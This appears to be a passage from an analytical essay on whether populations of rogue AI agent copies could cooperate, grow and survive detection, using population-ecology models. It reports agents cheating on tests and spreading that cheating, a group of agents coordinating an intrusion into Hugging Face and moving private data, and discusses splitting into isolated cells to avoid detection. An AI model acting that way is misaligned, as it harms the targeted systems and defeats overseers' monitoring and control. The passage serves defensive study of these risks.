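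This is limited evidence about capable AI copies. Johnson calculated the result for identical learners instead of measuring it. Johnson also set the simple agents' rate of attempts to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know. The models were tiny by current standards and could not talk to each other. The Toronto worm's copies avoided a similar problem by reserving targets.

However, communication did not prevent overload at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, sustained traffic from agents caused an outage in the internal service that carried their messages. The repair erased an earlier message board, but agents had built a new one by 8 July.

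### Larger groups are easier to notice

That outage is also an example of detection rising with population size. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the population loses the same share of its members at any size, but they suggest an extension in which losses rise with N. In their example, the first doubling raises the success rate by 2.2 percentage points, and later doublings raise it by less. If extra detection raised the required success rate by more than 2.2 points with every doubling, the population's success rate would never catch up with it.

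The alert that led OpenAI to discover the group came on 19 July, about a week after the group's activity had peaked. A team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not understand its significance. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it was not running on those tests.

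Agents could reduce the risk of detection by splitting into small cells with no contact between them, as Wijk has suggested rogue agents might, but they would lose much of the benefit of a larger population. In the worked example, 10,000 copies in isolated cells of 100 would form a hundred populations, each below the threshold of 463. To regain that benefit, the cells would have to share their discoveries, and defenders can look for any channel they use to do so.

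### When cheating spreads

Cheating could break up a group from inside, as selfish queens might eventually do to an ant supercolony. In experiments, one kind of cheating spread easily between AI agents, though not the kind that would harm the group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by breaking a rule in its instructions.

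Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Rejecting the work gave limited protection, since 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that, in nearly every case, a reviewer had rejected.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It rose only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem.

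These agents broke a rule that people had set, and their cheating did not harm their teammates. A rogue population might even benefit if cheating spreads this way, because members with scruples would be more likely to join in. In the Hugging Face intrusion, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did.

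Free-riding, where agents use others' results without doing the work themselves, would threaten cooperation more directly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents did not free-ride and were often keen to help even when it did not benefit their own task.

The volunteers may have given up little by being so generous, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and several volunteers believed that their own task was already lost. Copies that have to earn next month's rent would give up more by helping. Selection could also favour copies that kept their earnings, but that would take more generations than this group had.

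### Flaws that identical copies share

Crawley and Tanaka's formula lets the chance of success approach 100% as the population grows, which cannot happen if every copy of a model fails on the same problems. If those problems make up a fraction h of the ones the copies meet, the success rate cannot exceed 1 − h, however many copies work together. If the population needs a 20% success rate to sustain itself and h is 85%, it shrinks at any size. A population of different models could do better, since one model may solve problems that another cannot.

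The agents in the OpenAI group shared at least one time-consuming mistake. They found a way to produce correct answers early on, but believed from published material that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and many of the agents kept working for days without improving their scores. It is unclear how much their identical weights contributed to the mistake, because they had also read the same paper and repeated the claim to each other. In other cases the agents corrected each other, for example when one agent's confident prediction about system resets proved wrong.

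Vaid's results suggest that copies of the same model behave alike. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised one OpenAI model's cheating rate from 44% to 96% and another's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A trick that exploits one model's weakness may therefore work on nearly every copy of that model but fail on a different model.

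Even so, 4% of the most susceptible model's copies did not follow the example. If defenders found a trick that disabled 96% of a population, the rest could restore it to its original size in fewer than five doublings, provided that each copy replicates as quickly alone as in a group.

A strong Allee effect changes this result. In the worked example, a population of 10,000 would fall to 400, below the threshold of 463, and would probably die out without further action. A population of 36,000 would fall to 1,440 and recover. Cooperation makes a large population grow faster but leaves it more vulnerable to a sudden loss. A shrinking Argentine ant colony may similarly lose food to its rivals and shrink further.

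### Do identical weights mean common goals?

Weights only partly determine an agent's behaviour, so copies of one model may not act alike, though arguments about large groups of AI copies often assume they will want the same things. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated when the shared record of teammates' work was empty and nothing told them how the system accepted work. With the same weights, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and had read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

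Even copies with the same goal can conflict if the goal refers to the agent that holds it. Two copies that each want to keep their own server running become rivals if there is money for only one. They would not have this conflict if both wanted a particular company to fail. Copies that work for different owners may be rivals from the start.

The OpenAI agents cooperated even though they had different tasks. About 95% of them ran on the same model, but that may not be why they cooperated. They also faced the same scorer, so one general way to fool it would have helped them all. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings and believes this tendency carried over. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined, so the group did not need identical weights.

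Identical weights were also not enough to make every agent cooperate. Some read the messages and left, one after reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Others vetoed particular plans or acted to stop the transfer of private data.

Memory can make copies diverge or keep them united. When Vaid's agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Copies that pass on only short notes may therefore lose attitudes their predecessors picked up from experience, while goals that are written down are more likely to survive. To stay united, a population would have to keep its copies' instructions and memories consistent, which requires regular communication between them.
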